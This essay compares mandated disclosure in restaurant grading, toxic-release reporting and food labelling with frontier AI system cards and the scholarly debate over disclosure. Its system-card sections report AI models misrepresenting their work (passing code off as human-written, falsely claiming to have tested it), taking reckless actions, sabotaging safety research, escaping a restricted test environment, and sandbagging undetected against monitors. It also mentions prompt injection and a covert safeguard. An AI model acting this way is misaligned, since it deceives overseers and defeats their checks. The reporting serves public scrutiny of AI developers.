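Ho and colleagues also ran a placebo test, applying the original model to the other southern counties as if they had introduced grades in 1998, although none had. The model showed foodborne admissions falling by about a quarter there, much the same as in Los Angeles. The model also wrongly treated foodborne and other digestive illnesses outside Los Angeles as following the same trend, when one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this error shrank the estimated effect, and the effect disappeared when they also compared Los Angeles with the rest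 of Southern California.

In a reply of the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions in Los Angeles had fallen relative to central and northern California. They agreed that Los Angeles did not differ significantly from the rest of the south, and suggested that its grades might have made restaurants safer across the whole region. Handan-Nader and Ho (2019) called this implausible in *Did Restaurant Hygiene Grading in Los Angeles Immediately Reduce Foodborne Illness*. Southern California covers more than 55,000 square miles, and the decline had begun four years before the first grade card. Inspectors also needed months to visit more than 20,000 restaurants, so any benefit should have appeared first in Los Angeles and spread gradually. Instead, admissions fell everywhere at once.

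The outbreak is the better explanation for the fall in illness. Jin and Leslie's other findings still stand, since Ho and colleagues did not re-examine them, but they are weaker evidence that grading made kitchens cleaner. Customers noticed the cards and spent more at restaurants with an A, so owners had a good reason to clean up, and some probably did. But the hospital records were the main evidence that scores rose because kitchens were cleaner rather than because inspectors were more generous.

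### Where almost everyone gets an A

San Diego has graded restaurants since 1947. Ho downloaded the county's inspection records in November 2011 and found that 703 restaurants had a latest score of 90, the minimum for an A, while two had an 89. Of 8,941 graded restaurants, eight had a B and none had a C. One inspector told a newspaper that some colleagues would give a B for an 89, but said, "I usually warn somebody at that point." Restaurants that missed an A could pay for another inspection, and half of them were back above 90 within a week. Because nearly every restaurant had an A, the grade rarely helped a diner choose between two of them, though San Diego's kitchens may all have been fairly clean.

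New York's grades, introduced in 2010, varied much more, but a restaurant's score in one year did little to predict its later score. Ho blames the complexity of the inspection. New York's system had 1,286 possible violation points, with as many as 28 for a single violation, so two inspectors could easily score the same kitchen differently. Inspectors also spent time settling grades, which left them less time for the restaurants that posed the greatest risk. Ho found no measurable health benefit, although the grades were then less than two years old.

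A later study with more data was more favourable. According to Food Safety News' *Letter grades for restaurants helped reduce Salmonella illnesses in New York City* (2018), Melanie Firestone and Craig Hedberg found that salmonella infections in New York City fell by 5.3% a year relative to the rest of the state from 2011 to 2015, compared with the five years before. That would add up to a fall of almost a quarter over the period. This is the best evidence that grades prevent illness, but it again compares one city with the rest of its state. Such a comparison can mislead badly when something else changes in one of the two places, as happened in Los Angeles.

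Letters are also hard to compare between cities. In Louisville, a score of 85 earned an A and 84 a C. The city had lowered its threshold for an A from 93 to 90 and then to 85, all in 2011, so a restaurant could move up a grade without improving its score. The Transparency Policy Project notes that some critics say the scoring penalises normal ways of preparing food in certain ethnic cuisines.

The evidence that diners respond to hygiene information is stronger. In San Francisco, researchers worked with the review site Yelp to show the city's existing inspection scores on restaurants' pages, where people would see them while deciding where to eat. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports that this reduced customers' intentions to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to higher-scoring ones. A warning shown only on the pages of restaurants with poor scores reduced those intentions by a further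 9%, and restaurants that received a warning became less likely to receive a second.

### The toxic-release inventory

Congress created the Toxics Release Inventory in 1986, two years after a gas leak at a Union Carbide pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Factories with at least ten employees that handle more than a set amount of a listed chemical must tell the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) each year how many pounds of it they released into the air, water and land. The agency publishes the figures for each plant, but the law behind the inventory doesn't limit the releases. Few people check a list of factory emissions before buying something, so any effect the inventory had came through public pressure.

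The first figures, for 1987, came out in 1989. Journalists and environmental groups quickly turned them into rankings, and the National Wildlife Federation published a list of the 500 worst polluters. James Hamilton found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in stock market value on the day the data appeared. Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

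Some managers acted before the public had seen the numbers. In 1988, just before the first toxic-release reports were due, Monsanto's chief executive promised to cut the company's toxic air emissions by 90% within about four years. Many companies had never added up their releases before. A manager who learns that a plant is losing a million pounds of solvent a year may want to stop the waste even if the public never finds out.

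Reported releases of the chemicals that stayed on the list throughout fell by nearly half between 1988 and the late 1990s. Nobody had collected comparable figures before the inventory existed, so it is impossible to tell whether releases were already falling. Other policies were also pushing them down. The Clean Air Act of 1990 tightened limits on toxic air pollution, and from 1991 the EPA asked companies to make voluntary cuts in 17 priority chemicals.

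Some of the fall in reported releases did not reflect lower emissions. The law allows companies to estimate their releases instead of measuring them, so a company can report a reduction after changing its formula, even if it emits as much as before. When the National Wildlife Federation asked plants about their largest early reductions, it found that many came from changes in reporting rules or estimation methods. Thomas Natan and Catherine Miller later found plants that had relabelled their recycling as part of the production process and so no longer had to report the material as waste.

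The reporting threshold can also make releases appear to fall by more than they did. Suppose a factory uses 10,500 pounds of a cleaning solvent in a year and releases 8,000. The threshold for chemicals used in this way is 10,000 pounds, so the factory has to report. The next year it uses 9,900 pounds, releases 7,500 and reports nothing. The inventory shows a fall of 8,000 pounds, but the real fall is 500. Lori Bennear estimated in 2008 that plants dropping below the thresholds could account for up to 40% of the decline in reported releases in Massachusetts.

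Scott de Marchi and Hamilton checked the reports against the EPA's own air monitors in 2006. When plants reported large drops in emissions of a chemical, its level in the air did not always fall by a similar amount. They also examined the first digits of the reported figures. In many sets of real measurements, about 30% of numbers begin with a 1, and higher first digits are progressively less common. Reports for lead and nitric acid did not fit this pattern, which suggests that some plants were guessing or deliberately misreporting.

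Even accurate totals in pounds can be a poor measure of danger. In the inventory's first year, one of the largest entries was sodium sulphate, a salt of low toxicity that the EPA soon removed from the list. A company that replaces 10,000 pounds of a mild solvent with 1,000 pounds of a carcinogen lowers its total, even if the danger rises. Releases very probably fell, and publicity probably contributed, but the headline drop of nearly half overstates the inventory's effect.

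### Trans fat

Food labels reach people in the shop and change what they buy, at least modestly. In 2019 Siyi Shangguan and colleagues combined 60 studies of food labelling and found that it reduced calorie intake by 6.6% and fat intake by 10.6%. Labelling had its largest effect on manufacturers, who cut the artificial trans fat in their products by 64% and salt by about 9%, although there was no clear effect on several other ingredients, including saturated fat.

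Trans fat raises the risk of heart disease. Most of it came from partially hydrogenated oil, which manufacturers used because it was cheap and kept well. In 2003 the FDA announced that nutrition labels would have to list trans fat from January 2006. Many companies changed their recipes before the deadline, and some advertised zero trans fat on the front of the packet. The FDA later estimated that Americans' average intake fell from 4.6 grams a day in 2003 to about 1 gram in 2012. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also found 58% less trans fat in the blood of white American adults in 2009 than in 2000.

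The evidence that companies responded to disclosure is clearer for trans fat labels than for restaurant grades, because outsiders could test the food and the people who ate it. Dariush Mozaffarian and colleagues examined 83 reformulated products and found that trans and saturated fat combined had gone down in about nine out of ten. Manufacturers had mostly not replaced trans fat with as much saturated fat, which would have improved one line of the label and worsened another. The label can't explain the whole change, because New York banned trans fat from its restaurants during the same years, and lawsuits and news coverage had made it notorious.

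The rule also lets products with less than half a gram of trans fat per serving list zero. Five servings of a biscuit with 0.4 grams in each add up to 2 grams, close to the daily maximum the American Heart Association then recommended, even though the packet is marked "0 g". In 2012 Jenifer Clapp and colleagues at New York's health department checked 4,340 popular packaged foods. About 9% still contained partially hydrogenated oil, and 84% of those listed no trans fat. The FDA stopped relying on the label in 2015, when it ruled that the oils no longer counted as safe and gave most manufacturers until 2018 to remove them.

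### Weak enforcement and added sesame

Advocates of openness about AI training data often ask for "nutrition facts for AI". *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) argues that nutrition labels themselves have an enforcement gap, meaning that the rules require more than anyone has the means or the incentive to check. Unlike drug companies, food companies don't need the FDA's approval before printing their labels, and they calculate the nutrition figures themselves. In 2008 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the FDA's oversight of food labels had not kept up with the growing number of food companies.

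The rules also allow a food to contain up to 20% more calories, fat or sodium than its label states, so a 200-calorie snack can legally have 240. Most companies seem to stay well inside the limit. When Reiner Jumpertz and colleagues tested 24 common snack foods in 2013, they found an average of 4.3% more calories than the labels listed. Shen and colleagues are right that enforcement is limited, but a competitor or consumer group could still test the food and expose a company that lies about calories.

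Companies obeyed the sesame labeling rule but still defeated its purpose. More than a million Americans have a sesame allergy, which can be fatal. A law passed in 2021 made sesame the ninth major allergen that food labels must declare, starting in January 2023. Complying was especially hard for bakeries because seeds from one product easily get into the next. A bakery that left sesame off the label had to keep it out of the bread through careful cleaning or separate production lines. A "may contain sesame" notice did not remove that requirement.

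Some bakeries found it cheaper to add a little sesame flour to bread that had never contained any and list it as an ingredient. The restaurant chain Olive Garden did this with its breadsticks. The FDA discouraged the practice but said it was legal. Companies could not list sesame without adding it. In 2024, the FDA warned Bimbo Bakeries, a large bread maker, about labels naming allergens that were not in the recipes. The labels became more accurate, but people with sesame allergies had fewer foods they could eat.

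### Easier ways to get a good result

Restaurants, factories and food companies all had to report something simple that outsiders could compare, and diners, shoppers or newspapers might react to it. Their responses depended largely on the easiest way to get a better result. Food companies could afford to switch to other oils, so they removed most of the trans fat from their products. A factory just above the reporting threshold could reduce its reported releases to zero by using slightly less solvent, and a restaurant one point short of an A could get one from a lenient inspector.

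Leslie himself expected such problems if health insurers were graded. He told Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005) that insurers might pursue whatever the grade measured, even if it wasn't what patients most needed. He also doubted that one grade could suit both patients who wanted the lowest price and those who wanted the best care at any cost. Fung and colleagues found that disclosure systems are more likely to weaken over time than to improve, and argued that regulators have to keep ahead of the loopholes that disclosers find.

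Ho proposes keeping the letter grade in the window and also publishing the full inspection records in machine-readable form, so that intermediaries can check the grades and devise better ones. In San Diego, for example, the letters showed that thousands of restaurants had an A, but not how many had only just earned it. Ho could see that because the county had put the results of 37,040 inspections online.

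## Frontier system cards and their readers

System cards resemble the full restaurant inspection records that Ho downloaded in San Diego, with no equivalent of the letter grade in the window. But the AI developer chooses most of the tests, runs them and writes up the results itself. Some developers' cards have quickly become much longer.

### How long the cards are

OpenAI's card for GPT-4 had 60 pages in March 2023. The longest cards since then have come from Anthropic.

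| Card | Date | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 60 pages |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | 43 pages |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google), first version | April 2025 | 6 pages |
| Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | May 2025 | 120 pages |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | June 2026 | 319 pages |
| Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | September 2026 | over 200 pages |
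| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | September 2026 | about 28,000 words |

Google published its six-page card weeks after people had started using the model, and critics called the card meagre. In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. OpenAI published the GPT-6 Astra card as a web page, so its length is given in words. The word count comes from Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index of 28 models from nine developers.

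In *Model cards...collect 'em all?*, Campsie, Hall and wisdom (2026), who also produced the index, counted about 476,000 words in 22 cards from across the industry and the accompanying launch pages and test reports. The average system card was about 30,700 words long. Dividing 476,000 by 22 gives only about 21,600, presumably because the total includes shorter documents that developers call model cards, while the average covers system cards alone.

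Anthropic's cards are the longest on average. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, is slightly shorter than the average system card, so the average is a poor guide to any one company's cards. xAI published hardly any documentation of this kind before Grok 4.6 in August 2026. Some cards consist mostly of capability scores while others concentrate on safety tests, and the number of measurements reported ranges from a handful to dozens.

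At 250 words a minute, the speed McDonald and Cranor used for privacy policies, the average system card takes about two hours to read, and the whole collection takes about 32 hours. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card has about 582,000 characters, or roughly 90,000 words, and would take six hours. These estimates are probably too low for anyone who wants to understand the material, as the estimates for privacy policies were.

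Companies also publish new cards often. Free Systems lists new Anthropic models in five of the six months from April to September 2026, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all released models within about a week at the start of September. Still, reading the entire collection takes 32 hours, which is less than a working week. Nobody is paid to read the privacy policies of 1,462 websites, but an analyst paid to follow AI companies could read the entire collection.

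### Inside the 319-page card

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of vetted partners. One system card covers both, and its table of contents shows how the pages are divided among topics.

| Part of the card | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changelog, summary, contents and introduction | 14 |
| Catastrophic risks: weapons, automated AI research, misaligned behaviour | 42 |
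| Cybersecurity | 12 |
| Harmful requests, child safety, mental health, political bias | 18 |
| Safety when the model acts on its own, for example in a web browser | 11 |
| Alignment: whether the model behaves as Anthropic intends | 119 |
| Model welfare: whether the model might have interests of its own | 34 |
| Capabilities | 56 |
| Appendices | 13 |

Anthropic is unusually frank in parts of the card. It supported its view that Mythos 5 could not replace its researchers by describing five occasions when the model had let staff down. In one, the model tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. In another, it falsely claimed to have tested its work from end to end.

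Readers can learn a lot from the details in the part on biological weapons. A model reaches Anthropic's second, higher threshold if it can stand in for the scarce experts needed to develop new weapons. In one test, six teams, each pairing a biologist with someone skilled in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect rice against an engineered fungus. Graders estimated that such plans would normally take 72.5 working days. Three of the biologists were plant disease specialists, but two of the three teams without a specialist beat all three teams that had one. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment" than for earlier models.

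A two-page summary at the front covers seven areas. It includes the doubt about biological weapons and other bad news. For example, Mythos 5 had become worse at responding to users who talked about suicide and self-harm, and it sometimes took reckless actions to finish a task while apparently aware that they were wrong.

### What outside readers found

The analysis from Simula's Centre for AI Security and Safety focused on whether outsiders could check the results. It found that they can't check several of the strongest capability scores, because the tests relied on Anthropic's internal software and grading methods, very large computing budgets, or settings that customers cannot use. The researchers found much the same in cards from OpenAI and Google. They credited Anthropic with disclosing more than either company about how its models compare with competitors' and about contamination, which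 happens when test questions leak into a model's training data. But they noted that Anthropic had stopped publishing some contamination details it used to include.

Their strongest criticism was that Anthropic had reported worsening safety results quietly, under a reassuring headline. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, had found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. Anthropic's two-page summary omits this finding and describes the model's behaviour as "roughly comparable to Opus 4.8", the company's previous public model. A summary of the safety findings should have included it, although the ratio alone can't show how serious the problem is, because seven times a very small rate may still be small.

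The criticism is less fair on self-harm, since the summary does mention that decline and adds that new standing instructions for the model on Anthropic's own website had largely fixed the problem. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took the same pages as good news, pointing out that Fable 5 on the website followed the self-harm policy 96% of the time, compared with a previous best of 85%. The model did worse without those instructions, and many other companies' products use it without them.

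The two readings also differ on prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or file to take control of the model. Simula reports that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective at blocking such attacks. Mowshowitz thought the model matched the best earlier results overall but had become worse in web browsers. The summary calls the model broadly comparable to its predecessors and mentions a record score on one outside test. All of these statements can be true, because Anthropic ran several tests with different results. A reader who relies on a single intermediary would get only one of these impressions.

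Mowshowitz skimmed the parts that had changed little since earlier cards, and wrote that with 319 pages "you have to say 'okay sure'" and skip things. He could not ask Fable 5 about its own card, so he asked Opus 4.8 instead.

He still found several things that the summary leaves out. One test measures how often a model invents material that a user refers to but has not supplied. Mythos Preview, an earlier model, did this 6% of the time, Opus 4.8 9% and Mythos 5 18%. He also objected that Anthropic had run the tests of safe independent action only on Mythos 5. Most customers use Fable 5, which has extra safeguards, so the tests did not cover the product they get.

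Mowshowitz drew some of his conclusions by comparing parts of the card that are many pages apart. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 was nowhere near able to automate AI research, yet restricted its use in AI development for fear of speeding up other companies. These positions are compatible, since a model could help a rival without replacing its researchers, but Mowshowitz suspected that Anthropic's account was incomplete. On biological weapons, he accepted that Mythos 5 might fall short of the formal threshold but thought it probably posed the danger that the threshold was meant to detect.

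### The hidden safeguard

One paragraph in the introduction drew far more attention than any of these findings. Fable 5 had classifiers, separate AI systems that check for risky requests. If a request looked like an attempt at hacking or dangerous biology, the older Opus 4.8 answered it and the user saw a notice. If a request was about building frontier AI models, Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would deliberately make its help less effective. The original text stated that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user".

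A commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, quoted the paragraph within an hour of someone posting the Anthropic card there. The next day the programmer Simon Willison (2026) highlighted it on his blog, crediting another reader, Jonathon Ready. By then many AI researchers were complaining. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Nathan Lambert, who builds open AI models and called the policy "appalling", and Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, who called it "secret sabotage". Some of the critics usually sided with Anthropic on safety, and at least one had worked there.

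Anthropic gave way on 10 June, the day after the release, telling reporters that it had made "the wrong tradeoff" and apologising. It would now send flagged requests to Opus 4.8 and show a notice, as it already did for requests about hacking and biology. It would also give software developers who connected to the model directly a reason for each refusal.

There is strong evidence that outside readers of the card caused this change. Users were unlikely to discover the safeguard on their own, because Anthropic had designed it to go unnoticed. Anthropic's launch post describes the classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and attempts to copy the model, but does not mention the one for AI development. The complaints were about the paragraph in the card, and Anthropic's apology addressed the same point.

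*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces a statement in which Anthropic explained that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its limits, so it has to be more robust and takes longer to build. Hiding the safeguard had let the company release the model sooner. Anthropic might therefore have made the safeguard visible eventually even if no one had complained. But a reversal within a day, with an apology, is hard to explain without the complaints.

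Anthropic still restricts the use of Fable 5 for frontier AI development, so some critics did not get all they wanted. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that the company defended the restriction partly on national security grounds, since it did not want foreign adversaries to use the model to design better chips. Anthropic had estimated that the hidden safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, and it warned that a larger number of harmless requests might now trigger the visible one.

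In this case, disclosure changed a developer's conduct through a few expert readers, but the conditions were unusually favourable. The readers best able to understand the paragraph were also those it affected, and many of them were customers with large audiences. Anthropic had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public about a week earlier, so it had a lot to lose from a public dispute over trust. Neither the sevenfold increase in compromised safety research nor the doubling in invented material drew a similar reaction, although both arguably mattered more to the public.

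Other developers may draw the unhelpful lesson from the episode that they should disclose less. Mowshowitz pointed out that every AI company limits some of its models' answers in ways that users can't see. A company that leaves such limits out of its card gives critics nothing to quote, and Anthropic might have avoided the dispute by leaving out one paragraph. But if users had found out about the limits later, the scandal would probably have been worse.

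### What the changelog altered

On 11 June Anthropic published a revised card with a list of changes at the front. Anthropic had rewritten the description of the safeguard and deleted a footnote about models that had the earlier version. It kept a section on how the model had viewed the hidden safeguard, but labelled it as referring to the initial version. The other changes were small: Anthropic corrected labels on several charts, credited an outside organisation for its work on a virology test and switched to American spelling.

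The list shows that the safeguard has changed, but the new text replaces the old. Someone who opens the card today has to look in blog posts and news reports for the sentence that caused the dispute.

The 11 June list records no change to the two-page summary. The current summary mentions extra safeguards for "high-risk domains such as biology and cybersecurity" but doesn't mention AI development, so presumably the original didn't either. The paragraph was in the introduction, around page 13, in a section called "Novel safeguards", though news reports described it as buried in a 319-page document. A careful reader starting from the front would have reached it within half an hour, but someone who read only the summary and the launch post would have missed it.

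A second revision, on 25 June, corrected an error that had been in the summary for 16 days. Anthropic had put the risk from misaligned behaviour at "low" in the summary but at "very low", the level it intended, in the body of the card. Until the correction, people who read only the summary had the wrong answer on one of the most important judgments in the document. Anthropic uses the two phrases for different levels of risk. In its card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 that September, it raised its assessment from "very low" to "low" after recent incidents during cybersecurity tests.

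OpenAI keeps a similar list of changes to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Six days after publication, the company expanded the card's account of the limits of its alignment tests, adding that a lack of observed failures does not show that a model is reliable in other settings. It later corrected a set of health scores produced with the wrong configuration. The card has also grown since its release, with new appendices on two smaller models and on OpenAI's personal agents, called dots.

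### Who opens system cards

There are no public figures on how many people open a system card, how long they spend on it or which parts they read. Nobody has tracked readers of system cards the way Bakos and colleagues tracked software shoppers, and no public database counts requests for the cards as EDGAR does for company filings. OpenAI could probably collect such data fairly easily, because its card is a web page divided into sections. Anthropic distributes its cards as PDFs, so its server records would show downloads but not whether anyone read past the summary.

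The available evidence comes from people who write about the cards, who are the least typical readers. They include bloggers, technology reporters, researchers at Simula, and the Free Systems team. The Hacker News thread on the June card had 168 points in one archived copy, but readers can vote for a link without opening it. None of this shows whether officials or the companies that buy access to these models read the cards.

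Regular readers seem to cope with the length by looking for differences. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) wrote of Anthropic's November card, "At this point I've done a lot of these system cards," and said he would concentrate on what was new. He dismissed the card's training section in one sentence because it had not meaningfully changed. He had also found it helpful that Anthropic wrote part of the June card as a list of differences from an earlier model. Newcomers can't do this because they don't know what the last card contained.

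AI models also read the cards. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, an article on the September card, advises confused readers to ask an AI model for help. Readers who follow this advice may be asking a model to explain its own developer's report on it.

### The dispute over length

Supporters of long cards can point to how outsiders used the June card. Simula and Mowshowitz could contradict Anthropic's summary because the card also included the conflicting results. Long cards also lead readers to expect the same details in later ones. Simula could tell that Anthropic had dropped some details about contamination only because earlier cards had included them. If every card had been six pages long, outsiders would not have known those details existed.

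A developer under pressure to write less still chooses what to cut. Judging by the contents lists, Anthropic's system card shrank by about a third between June and September, from 316 pages to 210. Roughly two-thirds of the reduction came from the alignment assessment, which went from 119 pages to 49. The June card had 14 pages on evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested, but the September contents list has no section with that title. It also no longer has a separate entry for the test on which Mythos 5 had invented missing material 18% of the time.

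This could be good editing. In the September summary, Anthropic reports that the new model invents inputs less often than earlier ones, and a result can move to another section without disappearing. Mowshowitz had found that many of the June alignment scores "mostly go sideways", barely changing from one model to the next, but he was glad that Anthropic had run the tests, since a big jump would have been informative. A test with an unchanged result probably deserves a line in a table instead of several pages. But if the test disappears from the card, readers can't tell whether the result stayed the same or the developer stopped running it.

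Critics of long cards can also cite the June document. It took a specialist to notice that the rate of invented material had doubled, and even he was skipping pages. Campsie and colleagues admire Mowshowitz's book-length analyses but think the need for them shows how hard the evidence has become to follow. Mowshowitz thought that disclosing the hidden safeguard in the card rather than somewhere more prominent had further damaged trust in Anthropic. The 56 pages on capabilities also serve a different purpose from the rest, which is to advertise the model and help customers decide what to buy.

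Readers found the safeguard paragraph quickly, which suggests that length did not hide it from experts. This is weak evidence about the rest of the card, because nobody can count the findings that every reader missed. The paragraph also affected people who were likely to look for it. To notice a weak result on a child safety test, a reader would have to care about the subject and know what a normal score was.

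A long card can have a candid summary, so the dispute is partly a false choice. OpenAI opens the GPT-6 Astra card with seven numbered points and presents them separately in its *Safety overview* for people who don't want the full card. In the fifth, OpenAI reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and that, in tests where it was told to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being caught. Anthropic's September summary is four pages long, twice the length of the June summary, although the September card is shorter than the June card. The summary includes the increase in alignment risk, the model's weaker honesty under pressure and an incident in which the model broke out of a restricted test environment to read files.

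Mowshowitz mainly complained about how Anthropic judged whether the model in the November card had crossed its thresholds, a problem that neither a longer card nor a better summary would fix. Anthropic reported higher biology scores and again concluded that the model fell short of its second threshold. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted to know what score would have changed it. He disagreed with Anthropic about AI research. In June, the company had argued that its models were not dangerously speeding up AI progress, partly because it saw no sustained doubling in the pace of its own work. A few days before Mowshowitz's November article, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3. Anthropic still judged that its new model had not crossed the AI research threshold.

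## Why disclosure failed in some fields and worked in others

Anthropic changed its conduct within a day because of one paragraph in a system card, but more than two decades of privacy notices have changed little for the people who click past them. Scholars were debating such contrasts long before system cards existed. Omri Ben-Shahar, who ran the experiment on simplified privacy notices, and Carl Schneider, a law professor at the University of Michigan, think mandated disclosure fails nearly everywhere and can't be fixed. Archon Fung, David Weil and Mary Graham think it can work well, but only where readers and disclosers have their own reasons to use the information.

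### Four reasons to expect failure

*The Failure of Mandated Disclosure* (Ben-Shahar and Schneider, 2010) identifies several hundred laws that mandate disclosure in California, Michigan and Illinois. It then surveys research on whether such laws work, concentrating on loans, medical consent and contract terms, and concludes that they generally don't. Ben-Shahar and Schneider expanded the argument in a 2014 book, *More Than You Wanted to Know*.

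The book's argument starts from the observation that people avoid making decisions. Disclosure laws are based on the assumption that people who receive good information will use it. *TMI?* (Bubb, 2015), a review of the book, repeats some of its evidence against this assumption. In one study, half of patients wanted their doctor to choose their treatment. Employees typically spend less than an hour choosing their retirement investments, and many put off joining their company's savings plan for years, although the delay costs them their employer's contributions.

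Disclosures also accumulate. An American home buyer receives about 50 forms when the sale closes, and reading them at five minutes each would take more than four hours. After the 2008 financial crisis, a new consumer agency designed a mortgage form that did well in experiments, but at a real closing it is one of those 50. In The Regulatory Review's *The Failed Reign of Mandated Disclosure*, Ben-Shahar and Schneider compare people's attention to an overgrazed common pasture. Each notice a lawmaker adds takes attention away from the others, and no single agency has the power to reduce the total.

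Their next premise is that nobody can make a complex choice simple. Suppose a family can borrow $300,000 over 30 years at 6% or over 15 years at 5.5%. The shorter loan has the lower annual rate and would save the family about $206,000 in interest. But the monthly payment would be about $2,450 instead of $1,800, and the family may not be able to afford it. The family also can't judge penalties for early repayment or rates that change over time from the annual rate alone, and a form that covers all of this is no longer simple.

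Finally, mandates tend to grow. Politicians see disclosure as cheap and harmless, so they require more of it whenever a new problem appears, and simplified forms soon fill up again. Congress passed the Truth in Lending Act in 1968 and simplified it in 1980 because the forms were confusing. After the 2008 crisis, lawmakers again heard that the forms were confusing.

Ben-Shahar and Schneider argue that a mandate succeeds only if lawmakers, disclosers and readers all do a long series of unlikely things. If a law depended on ten independent steps, each with a 90% chance of going right, it would work only about 35% of the time. They would therefore presume against every mandate. They see no need to find a replacement first, just as doctors were right to give up bloodletting before they had cures for the diseases they treated with it.

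The premises about decisions and attention closely fit the evidence on privacy notices and software licences. The other two are overstated. A mortgage is hard to summarise because the borrower has to weigh many things at once, but a shopper who wants to avoid trans fat needs only one number. Mandates also shrink occasionally, as when the FDA removed statements from boxed warnings, and the SEC has proposed letting companies report half as often.

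Ben-Shahar and Schneider's argument is weakest on intermediaries. They accept that experts can digest complex information for everyone else, but they say these experts replace mandates and don't need them. That may be true of a magazine that buys and tests toasters, but the National Wildlife Federation could not have ranked the 500 worst polluters without figures that the law forced factories to publish. As Fung and colleagues point out, journalists, rivals and consumer groups look for hidden information, but only a government can compel companies to release it and report it in the same units.

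### Disclosures that instruct and disclosures that influence

Bubb, a law professor at New York University, accepts much of this criticism but thinks it applies only to disclosure meant to instruct, such as a page of loan terms. Psychologists distinguish slow, deliberate thinking from fast, automatic judgement. Loan terms help only people who are thinking deliberately, while a photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet influences people whether or not they stop to think.

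Congress ordered picture warnings for cigarette packets in 2009, and the FDA chose a set in 2011. Some people defended the pictures as a way to correct mistaken beliefs about the risk of smoking. Bubb used survey data to show that they would probably have done this badly. About 50 in 100 smokers die of a smoking-related illness, and 41.5% of the smokers surveyed gave a number that was too low. Frightening pictures tend to raise everyone's estimate, so they would have misled the other 58.5%, whose estimates were already about right or too high.

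The pictures seem better at getting people to smoke less. Canada introduced similar ones in 2000, and one study estimated that they cut the smoking rate by 12% to 20%. Calorie counts may also work partly by influencing people's choices. When Starbucks posted them, calories per purchase fell by 6% on average. Surveys found no clear improvement in customers' knowledge of calories, but more customers mentioned calories or health when explaining their purchases.

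Officials who want to influence people's choices must know what people ought to choose, and Bubb argues that officials who do know can often achieve more with a direct rule. For example, hardly anyone gains from paying high fees for a retirement fund that performs no better than a cheap one, so a ban on expensive funds in workplace retirement plans would probably do more than any label.

Bubb also objects to a presumption against all disclosure and would judge each mandate on its own evidence. Ben-Shahar and Schneider had cited the disappointing results of restaurant grading in San Diego and New York, and Bubb replied that they should have asked what Los Angeles had done better. Later work by Ho and colleagues suggests that the apparent success in Los Angeles was mainly due to the end of a salmonella outbreak. This undermines Bubb's example, but the finding came from studying a single case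 closely, as Bubb recommends.

Eric Orts, a professor at the Wharton School, offers a different reply in The Regulatory Review's *Defending Disclosure*. Orts names several successes that the book leaves out, including greenhouse gas reporting and the Energy Star label for efficient products, but gives little evidence that they work. Orts also cites passports and tax returns, but these aren't relevant because governments collect that information for their own use and can punish people who withhold it.

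Orts's objection to what the book counts as mandated disclosure is more persuasive. The book includes a picture of the enormous scroll of terms that iTunes customers accept, but Apple's lawyers wrote many of those terms to protect the company, and no law required them. Companies also wrote the software licences that Bakos and colleagues studied. People's failure to read those licences is good evidence that long documents go unread, but weak evidence about mandates that fix a document's content and format.

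### Eight policies compared

Fung and colleagues start from what readers and disclosers are already trying to do. Readers routinely use information in their decisions if they value it, can understand it, and receive it in a usable form when and where they make their choices. Hospital safety ratings, for example, are generally not available in the doctor's office, where patients could use them. Similarly, a company that discloses information has to notice that its customers have reacted, understand why, and have something to gain by responding. A cereal maker losing sales of a sugary brand may blame a rival's advertising when shoppers want something healthier.

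Fung and colleagues call the combination double-sided embeddedness and consider it the most important condition for success, provided the information is accurate. It isn't sufficient, because readers may use the information for purposes lawmakers didn't intend. *From Food to Finance* (Fung, Graham and colleagues, 2005) gives the example of laws that reveal where convicted sex offenders live. Lawmakers wanted neighbours to be watchful, but some neighbours attacked the offenders.

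In their 2004 paper they rated eight American policies.

| What the policy discloses | Rating | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Company finances | Highly effective | Investors and analysts use the reports routinely, and managers watch how investors respond |
| Restaurant hygiene in Los Angeles | Highly effective | Diners see the grade at the door, and owners notice when customers leave |
| Mortgage lending by race, income and area | Highly effective | Community groups and regulators use the figures to put pressure on banks |
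| Nutrients in food | Moderately effective | The label is in the right place, but many shoppers don't understand or use it |
| Toxic releases | Moderately effective | Regulators and large companies reacted, but home buyers and shoppers mostly didn't |
| Chemical hazards at work | Moderately effective | Some employers switched to safer chemicals, but workers found the data sheets hard to use |
| Hospital errors | Ineffective | Errors are hard to define, and few patients choose a hospital by its record |
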